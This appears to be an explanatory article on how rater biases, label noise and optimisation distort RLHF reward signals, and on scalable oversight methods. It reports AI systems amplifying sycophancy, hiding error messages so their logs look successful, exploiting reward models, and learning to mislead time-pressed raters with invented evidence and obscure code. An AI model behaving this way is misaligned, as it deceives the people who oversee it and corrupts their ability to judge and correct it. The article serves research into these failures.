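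A developer can test whether suggested scores influence raters by showing different suggestions to randomly chosen groups. If raters shown a 2 give an average of 3.2, and raters shown a 4 give the same answers an average of 3.8, the 2-point difference in the suggestion has moved the ratings by 0.6. A third group that sees no suggestion shows what the ratings would have been without one. In ordinary work, the simplest protection is to hide other people's scores and the model's suggestions until the rater has given a score.

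Tired raters probably read less and rely more on cues they can see at a glance, which would make the length and position effects grow over a session. The developer can check for this, but each rater should receive the items in a different random order. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a change late in the session comes from tiredness or from harder items. If the share of choices going to the longer answer rises from 55% in the first hour to 65% in the fourth, shorter sessions are worth trying.

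### The rater's passing state

Raters' temporary states, including fatigue, may affect what they reward. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally, and delay practical advice.

They show with simple arithmetic how such a shift would get into the data:

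recorded preference = normal preference + share of strained ratings × shift in those ratings

Suppose normal raters split 50–50 between two responses, while strained raters favour one of them 65–35. If strained raters provide 20% of the ratings, 53% of all ratings will favour that response, and a reward model will score it about 0.12 higher than the other. That gap is small for one pair, but training can amplify a preference that recurs across thousands of similar prompts.

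Adding raters does not remove the shift, and shared working conditions make it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and the correlation within each team is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of rating.

In the first part of the audit, a developer with access to the rating records looks for preferences that drift during a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or when a whole team's conditions change. The developer must also rule out ordinary causes, such as a new rubric or a new model. In the second part, an outsider without the records can examine only the finished models. The outsider would give each model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure features such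 as how early a validating sentence appears. If the raters were strained, these features should be more pronounced in answers about distress than in answers about facts.

Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on real ratings. The paper, dated 30 September 2026, presents predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. The pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, only to check whether the measurements are reliable and differ between kinds of prompt. It could not show that strained people caused a difference, partly because GPT-4o supplied the preference judgements for the model's newly generated comparisons. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Warm answers to distressed users may also simply be good answers.

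An experiment would be more convincing. Raters could judge the same neutral pairs after either a distressing or an ordinary batch, in random order, with ethical review and the right to stop. Meanwhile, developers who already have time-stamped ratings can check them for drift with almost no extra work.

### Would anyone notice a wrong preference?

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the original 2005 experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed 87% of the swaps and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

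Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, an online research platform. Each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. On some trials, a second page showed the answer the participant had chosen and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer but described it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182, or 91%.

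Given two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant picked the one that connected the name with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That response was less typical than the 91% suggests. Wu had AI raters sort the reasons by which answer they fitted.

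| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave a reason too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

People gave specific reasons for the substituted answer in only about a fifth of the swaps. In a third, they defended their real choice without mentioning the mismatch, perhaps because they remembered that choice and barely read the new page. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since they were asked for a reason and not whether the answer shown was the one they had chosen. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

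The sample is also small. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86–94% for missed swaps, but this treats the 200 trials as independent, although all 18 objections came from 11 people. The answers came from one dataset, and many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with its original labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to remember which it was. Professional raters may also keep both answers on screen and rarely write a reason.

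The greatest limit of Wu's experiment is that it secretly swapped answers, which nobody does in ordinary rating. Even in the experiment, the system had recorded the real choice before the swap. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference data. The result still suggests that raters' written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose an answer, and that asking raters to review their past choices may not reveal a software fault that reversed them. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. The bug came to light only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

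Replacing people with AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while six accepted it in 4–33% of trials. Some relied on their own written explanation to keep track of the choice. When DeepSeek-R1 first answered with only a letter and no explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still corrected the mistake almost every time. When Wu instead told the models that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. An automatic judge doesn't normally face an insistent user, so this last figure matters mainly where somebody's opinion is included in the judge's input.

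Wu's other experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on the results. Wu then measured each model's pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher reward, and its reward margin, the average gap between the two rewards. Reversing 16% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 33% halved the larger one's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

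Random labelling errors can shrink a reward model's margin without changing its accuracy. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the fitted reward margin is ln 4, or 1.39. If a random fifth of the labels are then reversed, A's share falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the margin to 0.75. The margin nearly halves, but accuracy stays the same because A still wins. A smaller margin is therefore not always a serious loss. A 4.5-point fall in accuracy is not trivial, however, because the smaller model started only about 17 points above chance.

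Accuracy also hid changes in individual verdicts. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its verdict on 11% of the test pairs, but the changes for better and worse nearly cancelled. It also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

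Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Even at 50%, the reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

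These results come from one dataset and two fairly small models, and Wu did not run full reinforcement learning. The larger model tolerated more wrong labels, so the thresholds of 16% and 33% may not hold for the much larger reward models that companies use.

### How well the remedies work

Randomising the order of answers is the best-supported remedy for position bias, because it cancels the effect on average, whatever the cause. For an AI judge, the developer can run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge's preference changes with the order. This doubles the number of calls but still costs little compared with human ratings. Randomising doesn't reduce bias from length, tone or agreement, because these stay the same wherever the answer appears.

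Length controls have a mixed record. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the influence of length also made reward models less accurate. Failures more than doubled on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. The paper also argues that when a developer corrects one bias, training shifts towards remaining biases, such as a pleasing tone. It is therefore safer to collect some pairs of equal length, and some where the better answer is shorter, than to subtract a fixed penalty for every word. The developer should check tone and agreement again after the correction.

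Slower judgements are not always better, although more time ought to help if bias comes from shortcuts. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to score an output with a rubric. The comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. The study tested the two formats, not the effect of time, and some of the comparisons' advantage may come from a preference for longer outputs, which extra time should reduce.

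Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before choosing, but did not test whether this helps. The lawyers' weak rubric scores do not show whether it would, because other people had written the criteria and about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons ended in ties. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changes to the interface and other interventions altered the preferences people reported in tasks involving sequences of decisions. Stating criteria may therefore make ratings more consistent by bringing them closer to the designer's opinion, which is useful when raters stand in for the designer but harmful when the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

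Telling raters to beware of flattery may have only a limited effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them, although the study concerned users and not raters.

Repeating items shows which ratings are reliable, though it doesn't correct bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. The resulting test is clearer but easier, because it leaves out the close calls.

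Developers can also use repeated questions to estimate the error rate, which the choice-blindness experiment could not measure. If each rater has a stable preference but errs at random 10% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). By the same calculation, a developer who finds that 27% of repeated choices change can estimate an error rate of about 16%, the level that halved the margin in Wu's smaller model.

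A repeated comparison should come days later, with the two responses in the opposite order, so that it also tests for position bias. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when asking people how similar two responses were, and also included pairs of identical responses. People gave the identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a preference task, a rater who keeps finding one of two identical answers better is guessing or responding to position. Repeats cannot identify a rater who always prefers the longer answer, because that rater's choices are consistent.

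Horter and colleagues correct for bias during training instead. An AI judge estimates the probability that bias explains a rater's choice, and suspect choices then count less in training the reward model. They tested this on questions that tempt people into known reasoning errors, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The final model was right 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with an ordinary reward model, and 67.6% after training with the down-weighted one.

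The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. Every question had a least biased answer that the researchers could treat as correct. With real raters and questions of taste, a judge that down-weights "biased" choices might only be overriding ratings that differ from its own. A developer who tries this should have people review a sample of the down-weighted choices, without telling them which answer the judge favoured.

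## Turning ratings into a training signal

A rater's choice between two answers does not show how good either one is. To infer quality from choices, every training method relies on a model of how people choose, whether or not its developers discuss it. If that model is wrong, developers will misjudge the answers' quality even when the choices are recorded accurately, and training can turn a small error into a large change in the policy.

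### Raters as noisy choosers

The usual assumption is that raters are noisily rational. They tend to pick the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. A number called the rationality parameter, written here as λ (lambda), sets how reliably:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (value of A − value of B)))

At λ = 0, raters choose between the two options at random, and at very high λ they almost always pick the better one. Setting λ = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

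Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1. Careful raters with λ = 1 choose A 73% of the time, and hurried raters with λ = 0.3 choose it 57% of the time. If the developer assumes λ = 1 for everyone, they will infer a gap of only 0.3 from the hurried raters' choices, as if those raters were careful but found the two answers almost equally good.

This does little harm if everyone hurries equally, because all the gaps shrink by the same factor. It matters more if raters take their time over jokes but rush through long medical answers. A real gap of 1 then counts as 1 for jokes and 0.3 for medicine, so training pushes harder for funnier jokes than for safer advice.

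The model also cannot represent systematic error. Whenever λ is above zero, it predicts that raters will choose the better option more than half the time, so mistakes can shrink the majority for that option but never reverse it. If most raters choose a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the formula gives that answer the higher value.

### Gains, regret and partial views

Behavioural science offers other models, such as prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Their 1992 experiments with gambles suggested that a typical person feels a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

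*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this theory into a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. A rater only has to mark a single answer as good or bad, as with a thumbs-up button. The method measures how much more likely the new policy is than the starting policy to give that answer. It then compares this change with a reference point, the average change across the policy's outputs. Training pushes good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it, with diminishing returns in both directions.

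Because of those diminishing returns, examples far from the reference point have almost no influence on training. If a rater accidentally marks an excellent answer as bad, and the policy already strongly favours that answer, the label has little effect under KTO. However, a correct label that contradicts a strong tendency of the policy also has little effect, so the policy may never learn from some hard examples.

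In tests, one model scored 53.5% on a mathematics benchmark after KTO and 40.0% after DPO, which learns from comparisons. Another model trained with KTO beat its DPO counterpart even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. KTO is still used, for instance in *MR-Align* (2025), which applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

These results do not show that raters think as prospect theory describes. KTO's default settings give good and bad examples equal weight, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got better results by giving good examples slightly more. Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, therefore contributed little. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that it may help when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

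The usual method assumes that raters who see only part of a task add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenge this assumption with two clips of a car. In one, the car races towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first clip, because only the second contains any damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

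Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results:

regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

Value here means the total reward that a perfect driver could still collect. Suppose the first car starts at a value of 10, collects no reward and ends at a value of −50. Its regret is then 60. If the second car starts at 9, loses 1 for the scrape and ends at 10, its regret is zero.

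Using regret also resolves an ambiguity in comparisons based on summed rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Comparing such clips by summed reward therefore cannot distinguish a penalty of 1 per step, which encourages a robot to finish, from a bonus of 1 per step, which encourages it never to finish.

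To test the idea, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The van gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed rewards did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better driving. Raters must know the best move to judge how far the van fell short of it. The conditions here were favourable, since the workers had practised the task and the researchers excluded those who misunderstood it.

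For chatbots, the choice between these two models often makes no difference. They give identical predictions when both options start from the same point and run to the end with predictable results, as two complete answers to one prompt usually do. The choice matters when raters judge only the first twenty steps of an agent's work or one turn of a long conversation.

Raters can also choose sensibly on the basis of false beliefs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI agent that installs software and can use a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with the error hidden is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message believes there is an 80% chance that the agent did not try and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the expected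 value is −1.2. At λ = 1, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time, compared with 27% for a rater who knew what had happened.

Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than it is. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a real example. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when sceptical raters assume that work missing from the log was not done, so the agent learns to fill the log with details nobody wants. The researchers prove that if the same events always produce the same log, then whenever training on such choices favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these problems.

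A developer who knows what raters believe can put those beliefs into the formula. In simulations with artificial raters, this led to the best action in three of four settings, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because even unlimited comparisons would not have settled that case. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the raters' choices contain no information about whether suppressing them is bad. Developers also rarely know what each rater believes, so showing raters the full log is probably easier than modelling their guesses about it.

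### A different λ for each judgement

Horter and colleagues' proposal of May 2026 to down-weight biased choices works by changing λ from one judgement to the next. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and a formula converts it:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The developer tunes the threshold θ and the steepness k on validation data. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a λ of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The estimated chance of bias depends on both the question and the answer chosen, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps nearly full influence.

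In this formula, λ can approach zero but never becomes negative, so training can ignore a suspect choice but not reverse it. If three in four choices are wrong, the right answer earns the higher reward only if λ for the wrong choices is less than a third of λ for the right ones. Using the same lower λ for everyone cannot achieve this. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values from 0.1 to 1.0 on simulated ratings in which three in four choices were wrong. Accuracy collapsed at every fixed value, but not when λ varied.

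Varying λ also raised accuracy at other ratios of wrong to right labels, from 47.9% to 82.7% with equal numbers of each and from 1.8% to 53.5% with five wrong labels for each right one. On TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, the model did about as well as it had before training.

The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. With this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. They also added noise until the judge was right only 57% of the time, and calculated that the adjusted values of λ would still do more good than harm, but they did not retrain the model using those values.

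### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

Once a developer has a reward model, training changes the policy to raise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting policy

The penalty β (beta) controls how far the policy can move. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

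new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Because training divides the reward by β before taking the exponential, a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

Suppose users state a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with them half the time and corrects them the other half. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% to 45%. This slight bias would arise if nine raters in ten had no preference and the tenth always chose the agreeing answer. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, each agreeing answer gets exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4 times the weight of a correcting one, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or about 88%.

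The result depends heavily on β and on how common agreement was at the start.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' split exactly, that all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, and that training reaches the ideal policy, which in practice it only approximates. The effect of a β of 0.1 also changes if a developer rescales the rewards.

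Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such amplification happens in general. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They start with a fixed reward and prove that:

change in agreement = covariance of agreement and exp(reward / β), divided by Z

Covariance is positive when two things tend to occur together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting policy's agreeing answers get more weight, on average, than its correcting ones. If every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes:

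change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers at the start. In the example, Z is the average weight of all answers, (7.4 + 1)/2 = 4.2. The change is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.4 − 1)/4.2 = 0.38, which raises agreement from 50% to 88%. When p is close to zero, p × (1 − p) is also close to zero, so a model that rarely accepts false claims has some protection.

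When optimisation is weak (large β), its effect on agreement depends only on average rewards. Agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. A developer can check this mean-gap condition by scoring a sample of each kind of answer.

The last step traces the gap back to the raters, using the log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer, averaged over every pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the mean gap. If the fit is only rough, a positive average still guarantees a positive mean gap as long as it is large compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs. Optimisation therefore amplifies a bias already in the ratings.

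Raters can choose one kind of answer more often overall even when the mean gap in log-odds favours the other. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the absurd answers' log-odds are so far below zero.

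The mean gap can also be misleading. In this example it predicts less agreement, which is true only if β is above about 10. At β = 0.1, the absurd answers nearly disappear, the other agreeing answers become more common, and agreement rises from 50% to 98%. A developer should therefore compare the average exponential weights at the β used in training, as well as the average rewards.

### Evidence and a possible correction

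Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested an answer. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and added that the answer was probably yes. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with open reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions.

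They then picked the highest-scoring of several answers from a different model. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result almost follows mathematically, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, but it shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict the effect of selecting among another's. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

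The 30–40% figure may reflect differences in warmth, length or confidence as well as agreement, because the model wrote one set of answers under a system instruction to support the user and the other under an instruction to put accuracy first. The reward models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

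penalty = β × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 7.4, or 0.2, which cancels the reward gap. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy ordinary training would have reached.

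The correction returns agreement to 50% in the example, so the model still endorses the false belief half the time. To apply it, a developer must detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true statements. The model may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by presenting only the evidence on the user's side. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

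A developer may be able to reduce the bias earlier by choosing who judges each answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than other raters do, because they share any misconception in the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly, but a developer could give the same pairs of answers to the prompt writers and to other people, and compare their choices.

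### Too much optimisation

The same mathematics applies to reward model errors that did not come from raters. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, so it will overrate some unusual ones. Those answers may be too rare at first to matter much, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including the overrated ones.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are plain and worth 0, and nearly all the others are good and worth 1. One in a thousand has a serious flaw and is worth −5, but the reward model scores it 2. The reward model scores all the other answers correctly.

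| Penalty β | Share of flawed answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −4.87 |

Optimisation first improves the policy by replacing plain answers with good ones, but past a certain point it replaces the good answers with flawed ones. The reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would choose the worst policy in the table.

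Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the classic demonstration of this over-optimisation in 2022. Because repeatedly asking people would have been expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. When they optimised against one of the trained models, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Results improved when the trained models were larger and when they had more training data.

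Replacing the learned reward model has not removed the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a rubric and an AI judge instead, stronger judges rejected a growing share of the credit that the trained model received. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias may not be enough either, if optimisation then moves towards the others.

The best protection is a measure that training does not optimise. At regular intervals, a developer can ask people to compare new outputs with those of an earlier version, without saying which is which, and stop training when people no longer prefer the new ones. About 400 independent comparisons are enough to measure the preference to within five percentage points. The raters must also be able to recognise flaws that the reward model misses, or their ratings will repeat its mistakes.

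### Does label noise average out?

Some developers think rating errors matter little at scale, because a large model with enough data averages them out. This is well supported when the errors are random. Random errors shrink the reward gap between answers without changing which answer scores higher, and more data makes the estimate steadier. Horter and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Burns and others, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model.

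Averaging reduces rating errors that can't be predicted from the prompt or the answers. If raters' mistakes follow the length, tone or agreeableness of an answer, a reward model can learn that pattern just as it learns a real preference, and more data helps it do so. Twenty comparisons are too few to distinguish a 55% preference for agreement from an even split, but 20,000 are more than enough. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the bias remains in full even with unlimited ratings and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

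In Horter and colleagues' simulations, ordinary training on labels that were half right and half wrong made the model slightly more accurate. But when three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer and a quarter favoured the correct one, training almost eliminated the correct answers, as the amplification formula would predict.

Random error can also do harm by weakening a good signal while a bias stays strong. Suppose a safe answer has an advantage of 1.10 for its content, and an unsafe answer has an advantage of 0.60 for its confident tone. The safe answer leads by 0.50. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the safe answer ends up as 99% of the policy's output. Now suppose hurried raters notice only half the difference in content but all of the difference in tone. The safe answer then trails by 0.05 and ends up as 38% of the output.

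Larger models do not reliably solve this. On ImageNet, larger networks reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often than smaller ones did. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on a similar share of questions regardless of size, although the largest was small by commercial standards.

Before buying more ratings, a developer can have careful experts judge a few hundred of the same pairs again, and check whether length, tone or agreement with the user predicts where ordinary raters differ from the experts. If none of these does, more ratings of the same kind should help, but if one does, more ratings from the same people will only teach the model their bias more precisely.

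## Helping raters judge work they cannot check alone

Experts can correct other raters only if they can check the work themselves. Few people can check a 2,000-line program in ten minutes, and almost nobody can check a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Raters who can't check the work still have to choose, so they go by what they can see, such as tidy code, steady reasoning and quotations that look real. Training then rewards those features whether or not the answer is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long to check unaided.

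### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when raters run short of time. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a difficult problem. The programming reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem, because the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

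Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers. They could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

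RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
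| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The raters were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after RLHF. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the raters wrote.

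In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories. A model trained this way can learn to write convincing answers but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

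Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the human judging, so nobody has shown how well raters would have judged answers from the model given full stories.

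*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, which says that many developers cut long inputs and that the team withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check it. That is a fair model of a hurried rater, but the paper had presented its training as standard practice. The experiment is good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards only how an argument sounds, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

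Newer models also exploit judges weaker than themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained on mathematics using a weaker AI judge's verdicts and soon found answers that fooled the judge. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment does not show how quickly such a model would fool people.

### Splitting the task

Dividing the work into parts small enough to check can help. Raters can judge a summary of a 300-page book without any one of them reading the whole book if they compare each chapter with its summary, then compare the summary of the book with the chapter summaries.

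On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then letting the person pass parts of a larger task to that model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, so it can take on larger parts in the next round, and the process can repeat.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried task splitting on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into parts, answered them and gave a confidence level for each answer. People recruited online answered the parts where the model's confidence was below 80%, and could overrule its answers to the rest. The model then combined the answers.

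Splitting improved accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual searches. It did not improve accuracy on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. The results come from 122 test questions across eight benchmarks, about 15 each, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

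Detecting deception may be hard to divide among raters because the evidence often lies in how the parts of the work fit together. Two invoices can each look correct even though both charge for the same repair, and a rater who sees only one will approve it. Someone therefore has to compare the parts as well as check each one.

Simple methods of dividing a program into parts cut it after a fixed number of lines, which can separate a calculation from the line that uses its result. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) proposes training a model to choose divisions based on whether they enable people to repair the program, and how quickly.

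### Giving raters critiques or evidence

A second model can also help the rater by reading the whole output, pointing to possible errors and giving its reasons. The rater then checks each point in this critique and reaches a verdict. Checking whether the date in paragraph 12 is wrong, for example, is much easier than looking for any error in forty paragraphs.

An assistant's help is useful only if the rater can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 items. A rater who always follows it gets 80 right. A rater who corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but wrongly rejects 12 of its 80 correct verdicts gets only 78 right. Developers should therefore compare the accuracy of assisted raters with that of the assistant alone, as well as with that of unassisted raters.

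In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people who checked sentences without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

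However, people's majority vote was more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, higher than either achieved alone.

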